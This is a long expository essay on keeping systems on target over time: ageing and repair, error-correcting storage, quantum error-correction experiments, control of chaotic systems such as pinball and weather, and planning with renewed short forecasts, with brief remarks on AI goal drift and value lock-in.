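Senescent cells show how repair can weaken itself. These are damaged cells that have permanently stopped dividing and that cause inflammation. The immune system removes them, but a build-up of them slows their removal. Karin, Agrawal and colleagues (2019), in *Senescent cell turnover slows with age*, compared 16 possible models with repeated measurements of 33 mice. The simplest model that fitted was

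change in X = η · age − r · X / (κ + X) + noise

where X is the number of senescent cells. The body produces them faster as it ages, at a rate set by η, while removal can never exceed r, however many there are. The constant κ is the number of cells at which removal reaches half its maximum. To test the model, they damaged lung cells in other mice with a drug and watched the senescent cells disappear. Half were gone in about 5 days in young mice and 18 days in old ones, close to the model's predictions.

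With parameter values that fit human death rates, production equals 36% of the maximum removal rate at age 40, 72% at 80 and 100% at about 111. As the spare capacity shrinks, each new burst of damage takes longer to clear, and a chance build-up of damage becomes more likely to kill. The model's assumption that death comes when X crosses a threshold is surely too simple, but senescent cells do seem to be one cause of ageing in mice. Continuous removal of these cells lengthened the animals' average life by 25%.

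*A Nonequilibrium Internal-Time Model of Aging* (2026) gives a more general version. While repair capacity is high enough, the body has a stable state with little damage, and a threshold above which damage runs away. As capacity falls, the stable state and the threshold move closer together and recovery slows, until they meet and the stable state disappears. A control system whose parts are never fully repaired therefore loses much of its ability to correct before it stops working. Its ability to detect problems may decline too, since *Biological resilience in health and disease* describes older organisms as less able both to detect a challenge and to respond to it.

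The set points towards which the body corrects itself can also move with age. In *Network dynamical stability analysis reveals key "mallostatic" natural variables that erode homeostasis*, Pridham and Rutenberg (2023) studied two groups of people and two of mice, and found that most of the underlying variables stayed near stable values. The body kept correcting a few others towards set points that drifted with age, generally in the direction that raised the risk of death or dementia.

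### What a lineage preserves

Reproduction avoids much of this wear. A child grows from a single cell and builds a new pancreas, whatever the state of its parents' organs. The child does inherit errors in copied DNA, some of which weaken regulation, but natural selection removes many of the worst because animals that can't regulate their blood chemistry when young seldom reproduce. Copying and selection have preserved the regulation of glucose by insulin in vertebrates for roughly 500 million years, although no single vertebrate lives for more than a few centuries. Selection acts only weakly on faults that appear after an animal has reproduced, which is a standard explanation of why bodies wear out.

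An individual's set points do not last in the same way. Foy, Petherbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Hematologic setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype*, found that a healthy adult's nine blood-count set points are stable, and distinctive enough to tell that person from 98% of others. That combination is lost when the person dies, because children inherit a mixture of tendencies from both parents and settle at values of their own.

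Typical values for whole groups of animals also change. Birds and mammals descend from a common ancestor and both regulate their glucose, but birds usually keep theirs at about twice the mammalian level. Selection favours whichever set point leaves more surviving offspring, so nothing corrects a lineage's departures from its ancestral level. Some of a lineage's descendants will probably still regulate their glucose in ten million years, but their set point may well have moved away from 5 mM.

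## Keeping stored information correct by repeated repair

Stored information doesn't have to drift as a lineage's set points do, because a machine can keep several copies of a record, compare them and restore any copy that has changed. But the machine has to compare them often, as we can see from the simplest possible record, a single bit (0 or 1).

Suppose the bit has a 1% chance of flipping in each interval. Two flips cancel, so it is wrong only after an odd number of flips. If q is the chance that it is wrong now, the chance after the next interval is 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q), because a wrong bit can stay wrong and a right one can flip. Each interval therefore brings q 2% closer to one half, and after n intervals

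q = ½ × (1 − 0.98ⁿ)

After 100 intervals, q is about 43%.

With three copies and a majority vote after 100 intervals, the result is wrong if at least two copies are wrong. The probability of this is 3q²(1 − q) + q³, or 40%. The extra copies hardly help, because by then each one is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

Suppose instead that a machine compares the copies after every interval and resets any copy that disagrees with the other two. The vote then fails only if two or three copies flip in the same interval, which has probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or 0.000298. Otherwise, the reset leaves all three copies correct. The three copies therefore behave like a single bit that flips with probability 0.000298 per interval, so the chance of an error after 100 intervals is ½ × (1 − 0.999404¹⁰⁰), or 2.9%.

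| Storage | Wrong after 100 intervals | Wrong after 1,000 intervals |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 43% | 50% |
| Three copies, one vote at the end | 40% | 50% |
| Three copies, repaired every interval | 2.9% | 22% |
| Five copies, repaired every interval | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Without repair, you would need about 200 copies to get the error after 100 intervals down to 2.9%, and more than a billion billion copies to do the same after 1,000.

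With repair, adding a few copies keeps the bit correct for much longer. If an interval is one day, seventeen copies repaired daily would keep the bit for a billion years with a 0.8% chance of error. The sturdier of Schwitzgebel's chains of events had a 0.004% chance of lasting that long. But the repairs have to continue. If they stop for 30 days, there is a 0.6% chance that the majority is wrong when they resume, which is nearly as large as the risk from a billion years of daily repair. After a year without repairs, the majority is about as likely to be wrong as right.

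Unlike a heated room, the copies also have no separate set point. A thermostat's dial keeps its setting whatever happens to the room, but here the majority determines which value is treated as correct. Goal drift in its simplest form occurs when two of three copies flip in the same interval. The machine then changes the correct copy to match the other two, and no later comparison of the copies can reveal the mistake.

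### Shannon's theorem and von Neumann's unreliable machine

Keeping whole copies is a wasteful way to protect a long record. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that a noisy channel can carry messages with as small a chance of error as you like, provided that the messages are long enough and the rate stays below a limit, the channel's capacity. Storage counts as a channel from the present to the future. If each bit flips with probability p, the capacity per stored bit is

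C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If each of 1,000 stored bits has a 1% chance of flipping, about ten will flip, and there are roughly 2⁸¹ likely patterns of flips. A reader can reliably recover a message only if none of its likely damaged versions could also have come from another message. Each message therefore takes up about 2⁸¹ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, which leaves room for about 2⁹¹⁹ messages, or 919 bits of content. Shannon showed that encoding messages as randomly chosen strings comes close to this limit when the messages are long.

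A 1% error rate therefore requires only about 9% extra storage, whereas keeping three copies requires 200%. The theorem doesn't provide a way to build such an efficient code, but the best modern codes come close to the limit, as Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) points out. Even with a perfect code, late repair requires much more storage. If nobody corrects the record for 100 intervals, the error rate rises to 43%, and each bit of content needs at least 79 stored bits.

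Shannon assumed that the machine correcting the message makes no mistakes. In 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a computer could be reliable if every part of it sometimes failed, including the parts that make the corrections. He proposed replacing each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same bit, and performing each operation once for each wire. Between operations, a restoring stage shuffles the wires at random and feeds them in threes into gates that output the majority value. This rebuilds a bundle with fewer errors. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) describes this alternation of computing and correcting as the hallmark of von Neumann's construction.

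The restoring stage works only if its gates are reliable enough. Suppose the share of wrong wires is slightly below one half, by a margin m. A perfect vote among three wires raises the margin to about 1.5m, but if each gate outputs the wrong value with probability e, this multiplies the margin by 1 − 2e. The margin therefore grows only if 1.5 × (1 − 2e) is more than 1, which requires e to be below 1/6. *Maximum Error Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computation using Maximum a posteriori (MAP) Hypothesis* (2009) credits this figure to von Neumann. With gates that fail 1% of the time, about 1% of the wires are wrong after each restoring stage, however many stages there are. With gates that fail 20% of the time, every stage brings the bundle closer to half right and half wrong, and thicker bundles don't help. The computing steps add errors too, so a whole computer needs more reliable parts than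 the restoring stage alone.

Below the threshold, the extra hardware grows remarkably slowly. If the gates fail independently, the chance that most of a bundle goes wrong falls exponentially with its number of wires, R. Suppose that ten more wires make this failure ten times less likely, so that its probability per operation is 10^(−R/10). Over w operations, the chance of any failure is at most w × 10^(−R/10). To keep that below some acceptable risk δ, you need

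R = 10 × log₁₀(w / δ)

A computation a million times as long therefore needs only 60 more wires in each bundle. The total number of operations, including the repeated ones, grows in proportion to w log w instead of w. Von Neumann argued for this logarithmic factor, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved it.

Random shuffling needs long wires across the machine. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) describes a design in which each part interacts only with its neighbours. The design repeats each symbol a number of times that grows only with the square of the logarithm of the computation's size and length.

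A longer horizon thus adds little to the cost of correction per interval.

### Why the values must be discrete and the errors independent

These results depend on the record being limited to a set of distinct values. A memory chip can treat any voltage near the level for 1 as a 1 and reset it to exactly that level, which removes small errors completely.

A record that can take any value has no nearest allowed value to return to. Suppose three copies of a voltage drift at random, each with a variance of 1 per interval. If all three are reset to their average after every interval, the variance of the error grows by a third per interval and reaches about 33 after 100 intervals. Averaging them only once, at the end, gives the same variance, so frequent repair gains nothing here, and the record wanders like the perfectly insulated room. Forethought notes that almost all AI systems already run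 on discrete numbers, and that digital machines can imitate continuous ones as closely as anyone needs.

The errors also have to be largely independent. The seventeen copies fail only if nine flip on the same day, which is extremely unlikely if each flip has a separate cause. But if a fire scrambles all the copies at once, on average once in a million days, the record has an even chance of being lost within about 1,900 years. Keeping a thousand copies in the same building would not make it last longer.

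Keeping the copies on different continents prevents one fire from destroying them all, but it doesn't protect against causes that can reach every copy. The repair system can be one of these causes, because a program with permission to rewrite every copy can also ruin them all.

### Quantum memory below the threshold

Researchers can measure how well repeated repair works in quantum computers, because the parts fail so often that correction succeeds or fails within seconds. A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and reading a qubit directly destroys the combination, so researchers can't correct errors by simply taking a vote among copies.

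You can find an error without reading the stored information. With three copies of an ordinary bit, you only need to check whether the first two match and whether the last two match. If only the first pair differs, the first bit has flipped. If only the last pair differs, the third has, and if both do, the middle one has. You still don't learn whether the bits were meant to be 0s or 1s. Quantum error correction spreads one "logical" qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly makes checks of this kind. The checks also make errors discrete, because measuring one turns any small drift in a physical qubit into either a definite error or none.

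Google's quantum team tested such a memory in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024). They used a surface code, which arranges qubits in a flat grid and checks small groups of neighbours. Its distance is the smallest number of errors that can turn one valid state into another without setting off a check. Their largest memory had distance 7, so it could correct any three errors, as seven copies of an ordinary bit can. It had 49 qubits to hold data, 48 to make checks and four to remove qubits' excess energy. A program called a decoder worked out which errors best explained the check results.

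The theory predicts a logical error rate per cycle proportional to

(p / p_threshold)^((d + 1) / 2)

where p is the error rate of the physical parts. A larger code can correct more errors but has more parts that can fail. Below the threshold, the first effect wins. Above it, enlarging the code makes things worse, and *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), an introductory guide, calls encoding there "self defeating". Google's team saw both sides by adding errors on purpose. The error rates of the three code sizes crossed when about 20% of checks detected an error, and below that point the larger codes were better.

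Without added errors, each increase of two in distance divided the error rate by 2.14, and the distance-7 memory had an error rate of 0.143% per 1.1-microsecond cycle. With correction, the logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds on average, more than twice as long as the best physical qubit in it, which lasted 119 microseconds. A typical physical qubit lasted 85. Still, by the formula for a single bit, the memory would reach a 43% chance of error after about 700 cycles, or less than a thousandth of a second.

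The team estimated that reducing the error rate to one per million cycles would require a code distance of 27 and 1,457 physical qubits. Halving the physical error rate would cut that memory's error rate about ten-thousandfold, because it takes 14 simultaneous errors to corrupt the stored information.

Slow decoding does less harm here than an outdated reading did with the thermostat. In a smaller memory of distance 5, a decoder running alongside the experiment took 63 microseconds, or nearly 60 cycles, to give its answer. A memory can tolerate this delay because the decoder only has to keep a list of errors and correct the final reading. During a computation, some operations depend on earlier results, so a decoder that falls behind creates a backlog that can slow the computation exponentially.

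### The strongest results of 2025 and 2026

The pulses that operate qubits slowly drift out of tune, and operators normally stop the machine to recalibrate it. In *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025), researchers at Google and Google DeepMind instead gave the error-check results to a learning program that kept adjusting more than a thousand settings. They reduced the error rate of the distance-7 surface code to 0.077% per cycle. When they deliberately disturbed some settings, the logical error rate was 2.4 times as steady as with fixed settings, and 3.5 times as steady when they also retuned the decoder.

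So the controller needed a second controller to adjust its settings, and that one had limits too. It fell behind when the settings drifted quickly, and it had to keep trying slightly worse settings to find better ones. In the experiment it could do this between short runs, but a long computation would have to run on the worse settings some of the time.

Other groups, using quite different machines, have also found that errors fall as codes grow. *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025) reports a 2.14-fold reduction in errors in a system of up to 448 neutral atoms. A Chinese team ran a distance-7 surface code on its Zuchongzhi 3.2 processor, according to Geo.tv's *China challenges Google in quantum error correction with Zuchongzhi 3.2 processor* (2025). *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) describes the same trend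 on an IBM processor that researchers can use over the internet.

The lowest error rates come from Quantinuum's Helios computer, which stores qubits in electrically charged barium atoms. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) describes a code that keeps two logical qubits in only 20 data qubits. Doubling the code from 10 to 20 data qubits cut the error rate 4.5-fold, to about 46 errors per million cycles for each logical qubit.

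Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, did even better with a different code on the same machine. Their distance-7 memory used 73 qubits and had about five errors per million cycles. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* compares this rate with 772 per million for Google's best. Each increase of two in distance divided the error rate by about 12, which means that Helios is much further below its threshold than Google's machine. Making the code modestly larger should therefore improve Helios far more than it would improve Google's machine.

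The figure of five per million rests on three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles each, so the true rate could easily be three or nine per million. It is still clearly much lower than Google's. Each cycle on Helios also takes thousands of times as long as one on Google's chip, so Helios computes more slowly, but its advantage in how long its memory lasts is even larger than its advantage in error rate per cycle.

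### Errors that arrive together

Bigger codes eventually stop helping if some errors hit many qubits at once. To look for such errors, Google's 2024 experiment included a simpler code that protects against only one kind of error at a time, with distances of up to 29. Over 20 billion cycles, error rates fell steeply as distance increased, then levelled off at about one error in ten billion cycles. Six large bursts, roughly one an hour, caused the failures in the largest codes. Each burst hit about 30 neighbouring qubits. At that error rate, a memory would last about three hours on average, and adding more qubits would not extend this.

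Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, traced bursts of this kind to radiation. A particle striking the chip sends vibrations through it, which break up the paired electrons in the superconductor. The loose electrons shift the frequencies of many qubits for about a millisecond, or roughly a thousand cycles. The researchers counted 101 bursts in two hours. When bursts hit a working error-correcting code, the number of errors the code detected jumped. Binney (2026), in *Distinguishing types of correlated errors in superconducting qubits*, also found correlated errors that came from vibrations of the refrigerator.

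Errors can also persist in one place. In *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* (2026), Google's team repeatedly measured a quantity whose correct value they knew. More repetitions should make a wrong final answer exponentially less likely, and at first each extra cycle roughly halved the chance of a wrong answer. After about ten cycles, each further cycle reduced that chance by only about a tenth. This happened because qubits occasionally heated up into a state that is neither 0 nor 1, stayed there for many cycles, and spoiled every check nearby, so repeating those checks didn't help much.

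The team then changed the circuit to clear these stuck qubits. After 60 cycles, the error rate was at most 3.2 in 100 million, about a hundred times lower than before. Radiation bursts were the remaining limit. Lavasani and colleagues had a similar problem with barium atoms that slipped out of their two permitted states. Pushing them back with lasers cut the error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5.

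In each of these cases, the remedy was to change the hardware or the circuit until the errors fitted the code's assumptions. An earlier Google chip had suffered a damaging burst about every ten seconds, which kept its error rate from falling below one per million cycles. The team credits a redesign of the qubits with most of the ten-thousandfold improvement since. Helios showed no sign of long-lasting correlations, but its distance-7 runs totalled only 580,000 cycles, too few to expect to see an event that occurs once in billions of cycles.

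### A correct record and its use

Error correction preserves a sequence of symbols, whatever they mean. Archaeologists can copy inscriptions in Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, without getting a sign wrong, even though nobody can read them. If somebody enters a wrong number in a database, an error-correcting code protects it as well as it would the right one.

The symbols may also leave out what later readers need. Forethought gives the example of the Bible, which doesn't record enough of its authors' views to settle what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technology creates.

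A record can also change without any error. Forethought argues for using error correction to preserve the values of institutions run by general AI, but warns that error correction guarantees only correct storage and execution. A program that learns rewrites parts of itself in response to what it observes. If its goals shift in the process, every bit of the new version may still be what the program was supposed to write, so there is no error to correct.

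Somebody or something also has to act on the record. An instruction to keep a room at 20 degrees can survive for a billion years in seventeen copies, but it won't keep the room warm unless there is still a thermostat that reads the number as degrees Celsius and a heater that the thermostat can switch on.

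## Pinball, weather and the control of chaotic motion

An agent with an accurate record of its goal and working equipment may still face a system that magnifies every small error. Motion is chaotic if it follows fixed rules and never settles into a repeating pattern, while tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. Errors also grow by themselves in the worst of the heated rooms, but chaotic motion stays within bounds. A forecast becomes worthless once its error has grown as large as the whole range of the motion. A push given today still changes the motion much later, but nobody can predict how, and its effects wash out only in that sense.

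### Twelve bounces

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) uses a simplified pinball table to argue that chaos limits the skill of any intelligence, however advanced. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The ball moves without friction and loses no energy when it bounces. The player launches it once, aiming to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

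Imagine two balls approaching a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles. If the first ball hits at an angle θ from head-on, the two angles differ by d / (R cos θ). Each ball leaves at the angle at which it arrived, which doubles the difference between their directions. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

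2L · d / R

because cos θ is never more than 1. With these measurements, the distance grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the next disk in the middle might miss it altogether.

Heninger says that quantum mechanics rules out a launch more precise than the width of an atom. That limit seems too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the uncertainty principle alone would allow an error of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres. But a launch ten million times as precise would add only ten bounces to the forecast. Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that measuring a chaotic system more precisely brings only logarithmic returns.

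Heninger concludes that a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently, so there is a ceiling on skill that no amount of intelligence can raise. Heninger and Johnson extend this to other chaotic systems. Detailed weather forecasts, for example, are worse than historical averages after about ten days. They accept that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable when the details aren't, though in some systems even the statistics change unpredictably. (Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a related argument about AI and long-term planning.)

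### Why a limit on prediction need not limit control

Critics replied that prediction and control are different problems. Heninger's calculation applies to open-loop play, in which nobody touches the ball after the launch. It doesn't show how long a player who keeps watching and hitting the ball can keep it in play, and the argument about skill would not change if the limit were 120 bounces instead of 12.

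Professional players rarely let the ball bounce around among the disks. They catch it on a flipper, then shoot it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. One reply in the forum discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* describes the expert as keeping the machine in states where the player can continue to control it. Catching the ball also removes the accumulated error, because a ball at rest on a flipper is in nearly the same place whichever way it came. A memory chip does much the same when it resets a voltage to its proper level.

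The critics' best evidence comes from Heninger's own essay, which describes this style of play as a way of avoiding chaos. The ceiling therefore applies to anyone who has to forecast the ball's path among the disks, but a player can score highly without forecasting it. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, the research group that published the essay, also accepts that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the table.

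Heninger adds in a footnote that expert play makes for a rather boring game. Some ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and Heninger guesses that the designers wanted to bring the chaos back. Outside pinball too, an agent can't assume that predictable options will remain available if somebody gains when the agent loses control.

The critics also argued that speed, precision and force can substitute for one another. Suppose a player can steer the ball between the disks with a magnet, using a camera that locates it to within 0.1 mm. After each bounce, the magnet removes the error that the camera has measured. The remaining error, at most 0.1 mm, grows to at most 0.5 mm before the next correction reduces it again. The player can therefore keep the ball bouncing indefinitely, even though the camera is a million times less precise than the launch in Heninger's calculation.

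If the camera works only after every third bounce, the error grows 125-fold between corrections, to 12.5 mm. The player can either use a camera 25 times as precise or correct the larger errors with a magnet 25 times as strong. Fusion reactors rely mostly on speed. Their hot plasma would escape within milliseconds, but the control system reacts faster than that, so it can use fairly crude forecasts.

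A controller sometimes needs no observations, though most chaotic systems can't be stabilized this way. If you shake the pivot of a pendulum up and down fast enough, the pendulum will balance upside down. This open-loop control works because the shaking makes the upright position stable, just as insulating the leaky room would change how fast it lost heat.

### Small nudges at the right moment

The disagreement is older than the debate about AI. Around 1950, John von Neumann hoped that people would predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. In 1985 lectures, the physicist Freeman Dyson called this a mistake, because a small push to a chaotic system would only lead to a different chaotic motion. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000) describes Dyson's view as the conventional one until *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) presented a method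 that does what von Neumann had hoped for.

Their method relies on the infinitely many repeating orbits, all unstable, that chaotic motion typically contains. The system comes close to each orbit from time to time and then moves away. A controller chooses one orbit, waits until the system comes near it, and then makes a small change to one adjustable setting so that the system returns closer to the orbit instead of further from it.

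A one-line formula is enough to try this out:

next x = r · x · (1 − x)

When r is 4, x wanders chaotically between 0 and 1. If x were exactly 0.75 it would stay there, but any error doubles at each step. Near 0.75, an error e and a small change δ in r combine like this:

next error ≈ −2e + 0.1875 · δ

Setting δ to about 10.7 times e therefore cancels the error. Suppose x is 0.753. Without a correction, the next value is 0.744, which is twice as far from 0.75. Raising r from 4 to 4.032 for one step gives 0.7499 instead, so the next correction can be much smaller.

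If the controller may change r by at most 1%, it can correct only errors below 0.00375. The uncontrolled motion comes that close to 0.75 about once in 180 steps, so the controller may have to wait before it can start. Halving the permitted change doubles the average wait. In systems with more variables, the motion usually approaches an orbit along some directions and moves away along others. The controller only has to cancel the error along the directions in which the motion moves away, because the rest shrinks without correction.

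Random disturbances sometimes push the system too far for the controller to correct. In the heated room where errors grew, a controller with limited power was unlikely to regain control once it had lost it. But chaotic motion eventually comes back near the chosen orbit, where the controller can regain control. When Ott and colleagues added noise to a simulation, the system stayed near its orbit most of the time but occasionally wandered away in bursts, which were rarer when there was less noise.

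The first laboratory demonstration came later the same year. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) describes the apparatus, a 10 cm metal ribbon clamped at the base, whose stiffness depended on the magnetic field around it. A field that oscillated 0.85 times per second made the ribbon sway chaotically. A sensor recorded the ribbon's position once per cycle, and the controller made small adjustments to the steady part of the field. The researchers worked out the right adjustments from the recorded positions, without any equations for the ribbon's motion.

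The experimenters kept the ribbon in one repeating motion for more than 200,000 cycles, or about 64 hours, using perturbations of at most 9%. If errors doubled each cycle, forecasting that far ahead from a single measurement would require knowing the ribbon's starting position to about 60,000 decimal places.

Researchers have since controlled chaos in lasers, heated fluids and pieces of rabbit heart. The heart tissue was harder to control because the controller could bring the next beat forward but not delay it. At high laser output, control failed whenever the researchers changed a setting such as the pump power, and they had to readjust the controller. Later versions of the controller followed the orbit as the power changed.

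Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system. Ott and Spano (1995) point out in *Controlling Chaos* that the sensitivity that prevents long-range prediction also allows tiny perturbations to control the system. In a system that isn't chaotic, a large change in behaviour usually takes a large push.

The same sensitivity means the result is lost soon after the corrections stop. If the controller in the example above stops when the error is 0.0001, the error then doubles at every step, and x could be almost anywhere after about a dozen steps.

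### The data-rate theorem

Because an unstable system keeps magnifying errors, its controller must keep receiving new information. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem limits what information can achieve in a single action. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate at which a controller must receive information to keep an unstable system within bounds.

Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, review its many versions. The simplest covers a linear system, in which errors in each direction are multiplied by a fixed factor λ at every step. Control is possible only if the number of bits per step is greater than

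Σ log₂ |λ|

where the sum includes only the unstable directions, those in which errors grow.

For the pinball table, the theorem follows from counting possibilities. Suppose the controller knows only that the ball is in a strip of width w. After the next bounce, the strip is 5w wide. From a message of R bits, the controller can learn which of 2^R equal parts of the strip contains the ball, which reduces the width to 5w / 2^R. The uncertainty stops growing only if 2^R is at least 5, so the controller needs at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per bounce.

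With only two bits per bounce, the uncertainty still grows by a quarter each time. It would grow from 0.1 mm to 2 cm in 24 bounces, compared with four if the controller received nothing. Three bits per bounce are more than enough. Messages can vary in length, so seven bits for every three bounces would be just enough, because three bounces multiply the uncertainty by 5³, or 125, and seven bits can divide it by 2⁷, or 128.

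The bits needed for each unstable direction add up, so a system with ten such directions, with errors growing fivefold per step in each, needs about 23 bits per step. Kawan and Yüksel report that the same sum applies to nonlinear systems when the aim is to hold the system at a single point. In the previous example, errors near 0.75 double at each step, so holding the system there takes at least one bit per step.

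The required information rate doesn't increase with time. Keeping the ball in play for a million bounces takes at least 2.3 million bits in total, but an ordinary camera supplies far more than 2.3 bits per bounce. The controller can't collect all this information in advance, because measuring the starting position that precisely is physically impossible.

The information also has to arrive on time. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity*, showed that a noisy channel with enough capacity in Shannon's sense may still be inadequate for control. Shannon's limit allows the receiver to wait for the end of a long message before decoding it, but while a controller waits, the error it has to correct keeps growing.

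### Why weather is harder than a ribbon

Weather control works in a very simple model. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (2022), Miyoshi and Sun used the three-variable model in which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered chaos. The model's state circles one of two "wings" and switches between them at irregular times. They treated one simulation as the real weather and gave the controller only imperfect observations of it. It ran three forecasts and applied a tiny push whenever any of them showed a switch. According to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022), this kept the system on the same wing at least 80% of the time.

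The atmosphere has a great many unstable directions, whereas Lorenz's model has only one. In *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, Sawada (2026) argues that controlling the whole atmosphere is infeasible because the controller would have to act almost everywhere. Forecasters do control simulated atmospheres in a similar way, using observations to keep them close to the real one, but this involves changing the simulated winds, temperatures and humidity over huge areas, which nobody can do to real air.

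A more realistic aim is to control the weather in one region for a limited time. But errors grow unchecked outside the region and then flow in. Sawada estimates how long control can last as

T ≈ (1/λ) · ln[(γ + λ) · e(in) / (b · e(out))]

where e(in) and e(out) are the initial differences from the desired weather inside and outside the region. The controller reduces errors inside at rate γ, errors outside grow at rate λ, and b measures how strongly the outside affects the inside.

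Because of the logarithm, strengthening the controller gains little time. If errors outside the region double every two days, an already strong controller would have to become about twice as strong to gain two more days. Making it ten times as strong would add less than a week.

Sawada tested the idea on a simulated chaotic surface with 100 different starting states. Control devices spread over the whole surface could make it follow the desired path if they were dense and strong enough. The same devices worked only briefly when confined to a small square covering 0.4% of the area. They worked longer when the desired path differed from the natural one mainly inside the square, so it helps to choose a goal that requires little change outside it.

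Local control may still be useful against a storm. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) simulated a cyclone and a controller that selected, every hour for 72 hours, where to remove water vapour from the air near the sea. The goal was to weaken the storm slightly by raising the pressure at its centre from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. The controller succeeded in five of six versions of the experiment and failed in the one that restricted it to the fewest places.

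An earlier study concluded that cooling the ocean was infeasible because it would have to cover around 100,000 square kilometres. The new controller observes the storm and moves its target each hour, so it may need to act on less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, though it would have to cut evaporation there by 25 to 50%. The simulation supplied hourly readings of wind, temperature and humidity every 10 km across the storm, far more than anyone has for a real cyclone over the ocean. Sawada and colleagues say their results don't show that the method is practical.

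Real attempts to change the weather have used much weaker tools. From 1962 to 1981, the American Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them from aircraft, but never established that this worked. Miyoshi and Sun note that cloud seeding has had limited success, mainly because it works only in air that already holds more water vapour than it normally can. Japan now has a research programme that aims to reduce heavy rainfall by 2050.

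Even with better tools, somebody would have to work out where and when to use them. Finding the best time, place and size for a nudge is computationally impractical in a full model of the atmosphere, according to *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025). *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) tries to reduce the computation the search requires by using AI forecasting models in place of conventional simulations.

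An agent could, however, reduce hurricane damage without controlling hurricanes. It could press governments to stop subsidising insurance for houses on exposed coasts, so that fewer people build there. Like the pinball player who uses the ramps, it would be acting on something more predictable than the chaotic part of the system.

### What lasts, and what remains unpredictable

The ribbon, the steered pinball and the simulated cyclone all need a controller that keeps making corrections. One participant in an online discussion of chaos and superintelligence argued that an agent unable to keep intervening would have to put something inside the chaotic system that corrects errors itself. For example, nobody can forecast where the wind will carry a dandelion seed, but if it lands on suitable soil it will probably grow into a dandelion, because the plant regulates its own growth.

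The same participant pointed out that other controllers may already be in the system. If people notice the effects of a small push and correct them quickly, they can cancel it with much less intelligence than planning it took. To have a lasting effect, whatever the agent leaves behind would have to withstand those corrections as well as the chaos.

When control works, it makes a chosen quantity predictable far beyond the normal limit. You can be fairly confident that an expert's pinball will still be in play in ten minutes, but you can't forecast the path it will take. The researchers could have forecast the ribbon's motion two days ahead, but they couldn't have listed in advance the nudges it would need, because each one depended on disturbances that hadn't happened yet.

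Those nudges can have other effects. Suppose a future programme kept cyclones weak along one coast for a century. Each intervention would also slightly change the air that moved on to other places, which would change the weather there within weeks. The programme's operators could predict weaker storms on their own coast, but nobody could say whether any particular town elsewhere would get better or worse weather.

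## Planning with short forecasts that are renewed

A player who steers a pinball after every bounce needs to forecast only as far as the next bounce. Firms and governments also revise their plans as news comes in, but each change costs them something, and a sudden change usually costs more than a gradual one. In *Prediction*, the economists Millner and Heyen (2021) worked out what long-range forecasts are worth to someone in that position. They found that short-range accuracy can matter much more than long-range accuracy, even for a patient decision-maker who faces high adjustment costs and a very uncertain future.

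The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) contrasts a planner who can revise decisions with a farmer, who has to choose a crop in spring and can't switch if the summer turns out dry. The farmer needs a forecast for the whole season, while a planner who can revise in July only needs to know enough in April to choose well until then. Even the farmer can choose again next year, so a 20-year plan for the land may need no forecast longer than one season, as long as a new one arrives every spring.

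### Following a moving target

In Millner and Heyen's model, the best choice changes from period to period for reasons that the decision-maker can't affect. Suppose a firm sets its output x each month, and θ is the output that would be most profitable at that month's price. The firm's loss each month is

½ (x − θ)² + ½ α (x − previous x)²

The first term is the cost of missing the target. The second is the cost of changing output, and α sets how expensive change is. The firm minimises its expected total loss, giving each month β times the weight of the month before. β is 0.95 in most of the examples.

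The second term squares the change in output, so adjustment costs are convex, meaning they rise faster than the size of the change. Moving output by ten units at once costs 50α, but ten moves of one unit cost 5α in total. Millner and Heyen explain that a firm can meet a small rise in demand with overtime, but a large rise requires new workers, machines and suppliers, which cost less if the firm has time to prepare.

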